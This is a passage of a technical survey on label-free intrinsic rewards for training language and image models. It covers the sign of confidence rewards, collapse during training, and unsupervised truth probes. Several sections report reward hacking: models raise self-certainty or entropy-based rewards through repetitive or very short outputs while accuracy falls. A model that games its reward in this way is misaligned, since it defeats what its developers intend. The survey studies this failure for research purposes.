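| Medium and task | Signal | Signs tried | What judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: mathematics | Self-certainty, entropy or majority vote | Positive only | Correct answers | Gains, often close to training with labels |
| Text: general instructions (Gorbett and Shirazi) | Likelihood under a copy of the model | Positive only | AI judges | Won 63.0% against the original model |
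| Text: creative writing (PowerFlow) | Sequence log-probability | Negative only | Diversity and an AI judge | Both improved for four models |
| Images: generation from tokens (Chen and colleagues) | Self-certainty | Both | Four outside scoring models | Negative sign better |
| Images: generation from noise (SOLACE, CANDOR) | Recovery of added noise | Positive in training, both in offline scoring | Checks of objects and text | Gains in one run, large losses in another; neither sign informative offline |
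| Images: classification (Tent, AdaDEM) | Entropy | Positive per image; AdaDEM adds negative across images | Correct class | Mostly gains |
| Images: naming the main object (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki) | Vote share | Positive only | Exact class name | Worse on 11 of 12 tests |
| Images: other questions (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki) | Vote share | Positive only | Correct answers | Better on 7 of 16 tests, worse on 8 |
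| Robots: household tasks (Yong and colleagues) | Self-certainty plus task success | Positive only | Task completion | Gains on all three tasks compared |

The medium does not determine the sign. The table includes both signs for images and for text, and researchers have trained image generators with both.

The task explains the sign slightly better than the medium does. Only one row of the table compares both signs in training, so the other rows show that a sign can work but not that the opposite sign would fail. Evidence about the opposite sign is most lacking for language models, since He and colleagues note that all the certainty-based rewards in their survey favor high confidence. The task rule also has exceptions. The positive sign failed at naming objects, which is an objective task, and worked for following general instructions, which is open-ended.

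### Architecture, signal and standard of success

Differences in architecture cannot explain the pattern. Janus-Pro predicts image tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, yet the better sign for its images was the opposite of the usual one for mathematics. Chen and colleagues tested no other kind of image generator. Comparing their result with those of SOLACE and CANDOR does not isolate the effect of architecture either, because the signal also differs.

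What the signal measures matters more. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared several measures of a model's uncertainty with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlations were:

| Signal | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers to reworded versions of the problem | 0.557 | 0.532 |
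| Entropy of the answers across samples | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Token entropy and disagreement both measure uncertainty, but one tracks difficulty about twice as well as the other. Length doesn't measure uncertainty, but it tracks difficulty as well as either of the top two signals. Tracking difficulty also doesn't help a GRPO reward. The first two signals give one number per problem, so they would cancel as the entropy term in TTRV does.

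Signals can also differ in which tokens they count. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found that its confidence score separated correct from incorrect mathematics solutions better than perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a response's tokens are, which it attributes to perplexity including the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) trains search agents without using confidence. It rewards searches from which the original question can be reconstructed, and reports results comparable to training with labels. To prevent simple copying, it hides names in the search queries and leaves out the agent's final response.

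The standard of success can reverse the sign even when everything else stays the same. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki consider an idealized form of GRPO in which each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value and its advantage. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the reward, accuracy on a question changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[c] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Std}(r)}$$

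In the hummingbird example, suppose the other seven samples were all wrong and all different. If only "hummingbird" counts as correct, the rate is −0.15, so rewarding vote share lowers accuracy. Since a hummingbird is a bird, a grader could also accept "bird", and the rate would then be +0.33 with the same model, photograph and reward.

Under strict grading, negating the reward would raise accuracy at first by taking probability away from "bird". The negated reward still wouldn't be a good one, because each of the seven one-off errors would score higher than "hummingbird".

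The right sign is also ambiguous for open-ended writing. Gorbett and Shirazi call signals from a model's own outputs "inapplicable or poorly suited" to open-ended instruction following, yet rewarding likelihood under a copy of the model worked for them. Their judges compared single responses, whereas PowerFlow, which flattened its models' output distributions, also measured diversity across 30 responses as part of success. The same model and prompt might therefore need opposite signs depending on whether someone wants one good poem or thirty different ones.

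### Entropy trends during training

The evidence that seems to support the rule best comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with external rewards, using answer checks for mathematics, tests for programs, and an AI judge for creative writing. They then measured how training on one task changed token entropy on the others. Training on mathematics or programming lowered entropy on every task, and training on creative writing raised it.

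In a simple case, such a trend does reveal the right sign. Under the same idealized update, the entropy $H$ of a model's answers to one question changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\log p)}{\mathrm{Std}(r)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of each answer. Entropy falls when the more probable answers tend to earn more, which is when a positive sign on log-probability would be right.

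Real training breaks this link because all tasks share the same parameters. Mathematics training lowered the model's entropy on creative-writing prompts, although it gave no feedback about writing. Choosing the sign from entropy trends would therefore give the positive sign for creative writing under mathematics training and the negative sign under writing training. Li and colleagues suspect that training changes something like the model's overall temperature, which affects every task, though they did not measure this directly.

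They also ran an experiment that counts against rewarding uncertainty in writing. Lowering the sampling temperature during writing training from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 78.3% to 82.5%, even though training on writing normally raises entropy. The gain is modest, since other writing scores in the paper have standard deviations of about 2 points, and lowering the temperature is not the same as rewarding confidence. Still, the experiment is closer to a test of the reward's sign than the rise in entropy is.

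A fall in entropy can also be a by-product of success. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token fell throughout training, and that training on high-reward examples left it much lower than training on low-reward ones. The model was concentrating probability on outputs that earned an external reward, which made its outputs less diverse. This doesn't show that concentrating probability would have improved the outputs without the external reward.

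Chen and colleagues themselves relied partly on trends. They justified rewarding uncertainty in Janus-Pro's text by citing an information-seeking agent whose entropy rose during training. But a search for information usually has a right answer, so by their own rule the agent's entropy should have fallen.

### Differences between models

The right sign may also depend on the model. In Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's tests, the vote reward raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers, from 52.1% to 64.5%. With the same medium, task, reward and grading, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 45.5%. Yang and colleagues also note that the effect of minimizing entropy depends on the base model's initial entropy.

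*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports such reversals in language-model agents, where the correlation between entropy and usefulness changed sign across combinations of model and task. The paper rules out differences in scale as the cause, because positive rescaling preserves the order of the scores and so leaves rank correlations unchanged. Some of the correlations are weak, however. For Phi-3.5 on a set of programming problems, the rank correlation was −0.129, and an ordinary correlation became slightly positive when entropy was log-transformed.

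Commercial models differ in the confidence they state. In July 2026, Lee gave six models three short exam answers about happiness (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026). The models had to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and state their confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | +0.119 |
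| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | +0.015 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | −0.143 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | −0.273 |

Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The task is very narrow, since Lee used only three texts and chose them to be misleading, with the most formal one written by the youngest person. The correlations are small, and even GPT-4o's accounts for only about 7% of the variation in correctness.

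Stated confidence is also different from token probability, because a model can write "90" as its confidence whether its next-token probabilities are concentrated or spread out. Lee's results therefore don't show which sign to use for self-certainty or token entropy in any of these models, but they do show that a link between confidence and correctness in one model may not carry over to another.

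Training can greatly change confidence within one model family. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for all six but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 6 to 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

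Overconfidence alone does not reverse the sign. A model that is 99% confident in its correct answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so the positive sign works. The team also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true". In GRPO, all the responses are the model's own, so an equal boost to each would cancel and leave the sign unchanged.

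## Whether a correct sign stays correct during training

An intrinsic reward comes from the model being trained, so a sign that is correct at the start of training could become wrong as the model changes.

He and colleagues ran the broadest test of this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority-vote reward and once with the true answers, and tested both models on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model trained with majority voting did as well as or better than the one trained with true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed with the true answers less often.

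The team then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem for five different rewards. Nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Gradual decline, with no collapse in the first pass | Majority voting ignores individual tokens, and self-certainty sharpens less aggressively |
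| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers | Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1 |
| Token entropy, average log-probability | Repeated text | Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so they raise average confidence |

Suppose a 100-token solution has an average token entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 300 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average drops to about 0.13, although the reasoning is the same. Length and repetition are confounds, and a model can keep exploiting them after it can no longer become more accurate.

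The sign can also be right for one problem and wrong for another. In He and colleagues' 25 single-problem runs, three answers changed correctness. Two went from wrong to right, and on those problems the highest-scoring of the eight responses was usually correct. The third went from right to wrong, and on that problem the highest-scoring response alternated between correct and incorrect.

GRPO may make this worse over time, because a problem stops contributing to training once all its responses agree. Easy problems with a correct majority probably reach that point first, so more of the remaining training would come from problems where the majority is less reliable.

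### Shorter programs, higher confidence

Jin and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems with four confidence rewards, and compared these with a reward for passing test cases. The test-case reward reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench at step 100 and showed no collapse. The confidence rewards peaked early:

| Confidence reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end of a longer run |
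|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% at step 30 | 13.9% at step 160 |
| Sequence log-probability | 15.1% at step 50 | 13.9% at step 170 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0% at step 40 | 13.3% at step 150 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% at step 50 | 9.3% at step 200 |

Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, they averaged between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the confidence rewards and about 5,300 with the test-case reward. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent. In the longer runs, responses became even shorter with self-certainty but ended near the 8,192-token limit with the other three rewards. The same reward can therefore push length to either extreme, which makes the problem hard to correct with a simple bonus for longer or shorter responses. A KL penalty slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

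Confidence rose for correct and incorrect programs alike, so by step 105 it was less strongly correlated with correctness in the model trained on self-certainty than in the one trained on test cases. Jin and colleagues describe the correlation as weaker, not reversed. They measured it with the rank-biserial correlation, which is concordance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but they pooled responses to different problems, so the result does not give the within-group concordance that matters for GRPO.

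They also tested whether a correct reward could repair the damage, by switching models trained on self-certainty to the test-case reward for 40 steps. A model switched at step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the start, but models switched at steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The first 50 steps on self-certainty had therefore done no lasting harm, but the later damage was hard to undo. A likely reason is that GRPO has little to compare when a model's responses are all alike. A model trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% after a switch at step 105.

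Qwen3-4B, a larger model, did not follow the pattern. Self-certainty scored higher than the test-case reward from early in training through step 105, when the scores were 41.5% and 34.6%. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two rewards were almost tied. This run may have stopped before a decline, but it shows that the useful period can be much longer for some models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a longer response limit, even the best confidence reward scored lower than a random reward, at 14.5% against 15.2%.

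### Base models and instruction-tuned models

How long the gains last also depends on the model's earlier training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *No Free Lunch*) trained several Qwen models with self-certainty, token entropy and sequence log-probability as rewards. Base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their original accuracy. Each step used 128 of the 7,500 training problems, so the improvement lasted about a third of one pass through them. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics was an exception and kept improving.

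Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to initial entropy, which is usually higher in base models. To test this, they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with more of the base model had higher entropy and improved more. This is some evidence for their explanation, but blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so entropy may not be the cause.

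They found that most of the early gain came from better instruction following, and that reasoning improved little. Training also made words such as "but" and "wait" less frequent. Models often use these words when they reconsider a step, and tend to be uncertain when they write them. Rewarding confidence could therefore make a model less likely to correct itself.

This suggests that accuracy could rise and then fall without any change in the sign. Rewarding confidence might improve formatting but harm reasoning from the start. Accuracy would rise while the formatting gains were larger, then fall once the model had learned the format. The positive sign would then never have been correct for reasoning, even though it looked correct while accuracy was rising.

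He and colleagues found that base models also collapse sooner than fine-tuned ones. With majority voting, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards agreed with the true answers by step 200, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples stayed above 80% agreement. A Llama base model failed by step 40, while its fine-tuned version improved before failing later. High initial entropy may therefore both leave more room for improvement and make collapse more likely.

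### Self-certainty up, accuracy down to zero

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports the most extreme failure, which occurred when Qwen3-1.7B was retrained with Intuitor's self-certainty reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose. But the outcome varied between experiments. In another comparison, Intuitor's accuracy peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

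Accuracy collapsed even without extreme scores. The team gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group of eight and 0 to the rest, so the size of the differences in confidence no longer affected the reward. Accuracy reached 75.9% at step 20, then fell to 6.1% by the end of training. Randomly discarding 40% of responses while keeping Intuitor's original reward slowed the collapse, but accuracy still ended at 15.1%.

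The team's own method, SIF, keeps the positive sign but uses it more selectively. It sorts each response's tokens from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty within each of ten windows. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats three quarters of the others. SIF ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups whose rewards are all the same. In the comparison where Intuitor ended at 62.7%, SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%.

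This shows that a positive sign can remain useful for at least one full pass through the data. It is less clear which part of SIF is responsible. In one ablation, the team removed the windows and the length limit, so a response had to beat three quarters of the other seven on average self-certainty. Only the top two of eight can do that, so this reward is almost the same as the one that collapsed to 6.1%. Yet after 40 steps of training on test questions, this version averaged 46.8%, and full SIF averaged 47.2%. The ablation was probably too short, or its setting too different, to show what prevents collapse.

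### How one reward can help and then harm

The same team also proved that rewarding self-certainty can raise accuracy and later lower it, even if the reward's ranking of responses never changes. In their example, a model chooses among three ways to begin an answer: a wrong one with low confidence, a correct one with medium confidence, and a wrong one with high confidence. Their probabilities start at 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Training multiplies these starting probabilities by $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$, where $\theta$ grows throughout training, and rescales the results to sum to one.

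The last column of the table gives the within-group concordance, calculated from the probabilities. A pair made up of the correct answer and a wrong one is ranked correctly if the wrong answer has low confidence and incorrectly if it has high confidence.

| $\theta$ | Wrong, low confidence | Correct | Wrong, high confidence | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
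| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

At first, nearly all the errors have low confidence, so rewarding confidence moves the model toward the correct answer. Once those errors become rare, most of the remaining errors are confident ones. Accuracy peaks at about 52%, exactly when the two kinds of error are equally common and concordance is 0.5.

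After the peak, the positive sign is wrong for the model's current responses. Negating the reward at $\theta = 3$ would raise accuracy, but only by moving the model back toward the peak. If training continued past the peak with the negative sign, low-confidence errors would dominate again. Training with either sign eventually lowers accuracy, and the best available policy is the one at the peak.

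This deliberately simple example has one question and no KL penalty, and it does not establish that real models collapse for this reason. It does show that a concordance of 0.99 before training is a poor predictor of how long the sign will stay correct.

### More training problems, more risk

He et al. found that collapse also depends on the number of training problems. They trained with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, running 600 steps of 32 problems for every set. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across all three random seeds.

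The model trained on each problem 600 times when there were 32 problems and about 38 times when there were 512, so repetition alone cannot explain the collapse. The team suggests that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which supports this explanation.

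Small training sets suit test-time training such as TTRL. Training with majority voting on 40 AMC problems improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME without a collapse. A small set helped less in programming. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline came later, but self-certainty still lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used in training was correct. Even so, the model improved on AIME and AMC. Rewarding the wrong answers had evidently helped it on other problems, or at least had not prevented it from learning.

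Test accuracy is a poor way to judge whether the reward favors correct responses in training, because the improvement might come from formatting, more consistent answers, or better reasoning on problems where the model's confidence is more reliable. Training on the same 32 problems with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the majority vote.

### Collapse as a shared preference

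Adding problems causes collapse. Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the cause is a preference shared across problems, such as a tendency to answer "yes" or to write short answers. A theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain why adding problems has this effect.

Ding studies a simplified model that answers $N$ yes-or-no questions. Its score for "yes" on question $i$ is

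$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question, $v$ is a preference shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared preference. A score of zero means that both answers are equally likely. If $p$ is the probability of "yes" and the model takes a majority vote among three samples, the average push from the reward is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when the model favors "yes" and negative when it favors "no", so each question moves toward its current majority answer. Across all the questions, the scores change at the rate

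$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each question makes up a smaller share of the training. The second does not, because every question trains the shared preference.

If the model leans toward "yes" on half the questions and equally toward "no" on the other half, the pushes cancel and the shared preference stays at zero. If a few random samples then shift that preference slightly toward "yes", the push from the "yes" questions strengthens and the push from the "no" questions weakens, as long as the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. The shared preference grows, which unbalances the pushes further. This feedback stops once the model is confident about most questions. With more questions, the model takes longer to become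 confident about each one, so the shared preference has more time to grow.

In Ding's approximation, a small initial preference grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda^2 N G}$, where $N$ is the number of questions and $G$ depends on the initial confidence. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of about 0.62 for each question's preferred answer, $G$ is 0.514. The factor is about 2 for 128 questions, 14 for 512 and 37,000 for 2,048. In simulations with these settings, about 536 questions were enough for half of the runs to collapse. In the collapsed runs, every question received the same answer, so accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, while the majority-vote reward rose to almost 1.

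The threshold resembles the one He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any general preference for one answer. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when Ding added back a strong general preference.

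That is good causal evidence within this small task, but the theory was worse at predicting which ordinary networks would collapse. For one such network, it predicted almost no growth in the shared preference, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

### Lowering entropy for each problem and raising it across problems

Ding's proposed remedy adds a bonus for variety across the batch. If $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" on question $i$ and $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, training maximizes

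$$\text{majority-vote reward} + \beta H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. The majority-vote reward makes the model more certain about each question, which lowers the entropy of each $p_i$. The bonus is highest when the pooled answers are half "yes" and half "no". Training therefore lowers entropy for each question and raises it across questions, which combines a reward for confidence at one level with a reward for variety at the other. AdaDEM uses a similar combination for image classifiers.

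The calculation implies that any $\beta$ above one half should stop the shared preference from growing. In the simulations, a $\beta$ in this range prevented collapse and kept accuracy near 78%. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, while none of the 24 runs with $\beta$ at one half or more did.

The Transformer's accuracy still fell from 82% before training to about chance. The model became confident and gave both answers about equally often, but its answers were almost unrelated to the sums. The bonus prevents only a general preference for one answer. Training can still strengthen other shared patterns, including an arbitrary rule that divides the questions evenly between the two answers.

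The objective cannot penalize such a rule, because if a model swapped every "yes" and "no", the majority-vote reward and the bonus would stay the same, even if every answer went from right to wrong. Using both signs can keep the answers varied but cannot make them correct. Ding also warns that the bonus is unsuitable when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

### What changes when accuracy falls

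These runs are best described as optimizing a reward with the correct sign too far. Accuracy usually rises at first, and in Jin and colleagues' experiments an early checkpoint was as good a starting point for further training as the original model. SIF also kept its gains without changing the sign. However, some early gains may come from formatting, in which case the sign was correct for overall accuracy but perhaps not for reasoning.

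This description doesn't explain why the reward stops helping. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that confidence becomes less informative about correctness. That alone should make accuracy level off, because an uninformative reward has no covariance with correctness. A fall in accuracy requires another cause, such as a confound that favors worse responses, harm from training on other problems, or a reversal like the one in the three-answer example.

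Measuring within-group concordance in two ways at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations. Both use held-out labeled prompts. One uses new responses from the current model, and the other uses responses the original model wrote before training, with the current model recalculating their confidence scores.

| Concordance on new responses | Concordance on original responses | Likely explanation | Expected effect of negating the reward |
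|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The signal itself has reversed | Accuracy rises, at least at first |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The signal has lost its information | Little or no improvement |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | The model now makes errors that the signal favors | A temporary gain, as training partly retraces its path |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | If accuracy is falling, training on other problems is probably responsible | Further harm on these prompts, unless the other effects also reverse |

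In the three-answer example, the first measurement falls from 0.99 to 0.03, while the second stays at 0.99 because the order of the scores never changes. Jin and colleagues measured only new responses, so they cannot distinguish a change in the signal from a change in the kinds of errors the model makes. Both measurements need groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. If a model has collapsed to giving the same response to a prompt every time, its new responses have no concordance to measure, and negating the reward would have no effect on them.

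## Whether the sign can be found without any labels

Measuring within-group concordance requires labeled prompts, which a label-free reward is meant to avoid. Without labels or some further assumption, no number of responses and scores from a model is enough to determine the right sign.

### Two worlds with the same data

The four responses in the earlier example have self-certainty scores of 14, 15, 16 and 19. Suppose the first two give the answer 12 and the other two give 15. If the right answer is 12, every correct response scores lower than every wrong one, so concordance is 0 and the negative sign is right. If the right answer is 15, concordance is 1 and the positive sign is right. The prompt, the responses and the scores are the same in both cases.

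Any rule that chooses a sign from this material alone has the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that chooses the positive sign with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second, and so has an error probability of at least one half in one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because right and wrong can be swapped in every group of a larger sample.

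Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use this reasoning to prove a limit on what an agent can learn. Their agent operates a machine whose alarm either goes off once, at a time the agent can't predict, or stays silent forever. One action, available only at startup, reveals which. An agent that skips this action and hears nothing for a thousand steps cannot distinguish a world where the alarm never rings from one where it rings later. Any method of guessing the world from those observations has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds.

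Arithmetic is the same in every world, so a rule could find the sign by checking whether the answer to 3 × 4 is 12. But that rule has to do the multiplication, which makes it an answer key. A model that checks its own answers is an intermediate case. It uses knowledge of arithmetic, but its verdicts are also unlabeled output, and trusting them requires assuming that "True" usually means true.

### Assumptions that break the tie

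A developer can choose the sign from experience. Confidence has been a useful reward for many models on mathematics problems, so the positive sign is a sensible first guess for a similar model on similar problems, though it could still be wrong. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out this approach, but the experience came from labeled benchmarks and may not carry over to a new task.

Another common assumption is that the model beats chance. On a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly more than half the time, its more frequent answer is the right one, so rewarding agreement is correct. But the model has to beat chance on individual questions, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model is always right on 40% of the questions and right in 45% of its attempts on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 67%. The first kind of question contributes nothing to GRPO, because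 all the responses agree. On the second kind, the most common answer is usually wrong, so majority voting would tend to make the model worse on every question that affects its training, even though its overall accuracy is well above chance.

Beating chance is an even weaker condition when there are more possible answers. A model that is right 30% of the time on a four-option question beats chance, but it may give the same wrong option 50% of the time.

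### A probe for truth

Researchers trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations faced the same problem before label-free rewards became popular. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to identify what a model represents as true without using labels or the model's own answers.

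CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". The language model reads both, and CCS records its activations. It subtracts the average activation for each kind of statement, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves no longer separate the two. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability $p(x)$ that a statement is true. For each question, the loss is

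$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs.

Suppose the question is whether cats are mammals, and the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. The first term of the CCS loss is 0 and the second is 0.01. Reversing the sign of all the probe's parameters changes every probability $p$ to $1-p$, so "Yes" gets 0.1, "No" gets 0.9, and the loss is still 0.01. Only the original probe classifies cats as mammals, but the loss can't be used to choose between the two. The same is true whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, because the reversal only swaps them.

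If the two probabilities don't add up to 1, the reversal can change the loss. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05. After the reversal they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.02. This drop doesn't show which statement is true, because it comes only from the lower total of the two probabilities. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call this an unmotivated downward bias in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They removed it by making the second term penalize distance from 0 and from 1 equally.

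Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not determine which side is "Yes". They scored the predictions on each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They therefore used labels to choose the sign, though not to train. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for reading answers from the models' outputs. Reading answers from outputs didn't require labels to set the direction, because the words in a model's output already have meanings. The labels helped CCS only a little in one sense, since random guessing on 400 questions would score only about 52% under this rule, but they supplied the sign through a single yes-or-no choice per test set.

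### Using the word "and"

An appendix by Burns and colleagues describes how one could, in principle, choose the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one cluster and "cats are reptiles" in the other. If one cluster holds true statements and the other holds false ones, exactly one of these two statements is true. The combined statement "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must then be false, so the cluster it falls in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a statement that must be true, which identifies the true cluster.

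This works because an "and" statement is false if any part is false, but true only if every part is true. If true and false were swapped everywhere, "and" would behave like "or". The method therefore uses the meaning of "and" to choose the sign, and it assumes that the model evaluates combined statements correctly and that the probe still works on them. This is reasonable for a capable model and simple sentences, but it is still an assumption about the model. The team also used labels in its own evaluations.

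It is also hard to see how to apply this to a confidence reward. The rules of "and" and "or" don't apply to the self-certainty scores of two solutions to an algebra problem. A developer would have to ask the model whether each solution is correct, which would replace the confidence reward with self-checking.

### Features other than truth

Choosing between two directions helps only if one of them represents truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that CCS doesn't guarantee this. Let $h$ be any assignment of 0 or 1 to the questions, even a random one. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$ has zero loss. With 100 questions, there are $2^{100}$ such assignments. The proof doesn't show that training would find an arbitrary assignment, or that a simple probe could represent it. What training finds depends on which patterns are prominent in the activations.

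The team tested this by adding irrelevant patterns to movie reviews. In one experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting parameters, had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

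A third experiment is closer to the problem of choosing a reward's sign. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Half the texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used labels from only the other half to set the direction of each probe. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. No single sign made these probes accurate on both halves, and the labels from the easier half could not reveal the problem.

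The "and" method would not fix this either. Alice's beliefs can be as logical as anyone's, so combining statements could correctly separate what she believes from what she doesn't, but the result would still be her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and that this may not be true. Confidence rewards depend on a similar assumption, and for image generators the prominent feature was often simplicity.

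### Combining classifiers without labels

A result from statistics shows how much unlabeled data can reveal while still leaving the sign open. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, studied a set of classifiers that each answer $+1$ or $-1$ to the same questions. They assumed that the classifiers make their errors independently once the true class is fixed. When the two classes are equally common, the covariance between the answers of classifiers $i$ and $j$ is

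$$q_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy of classifier $i$, averaged over the two classes. The covariances come from the answers alone, so they need no labels.

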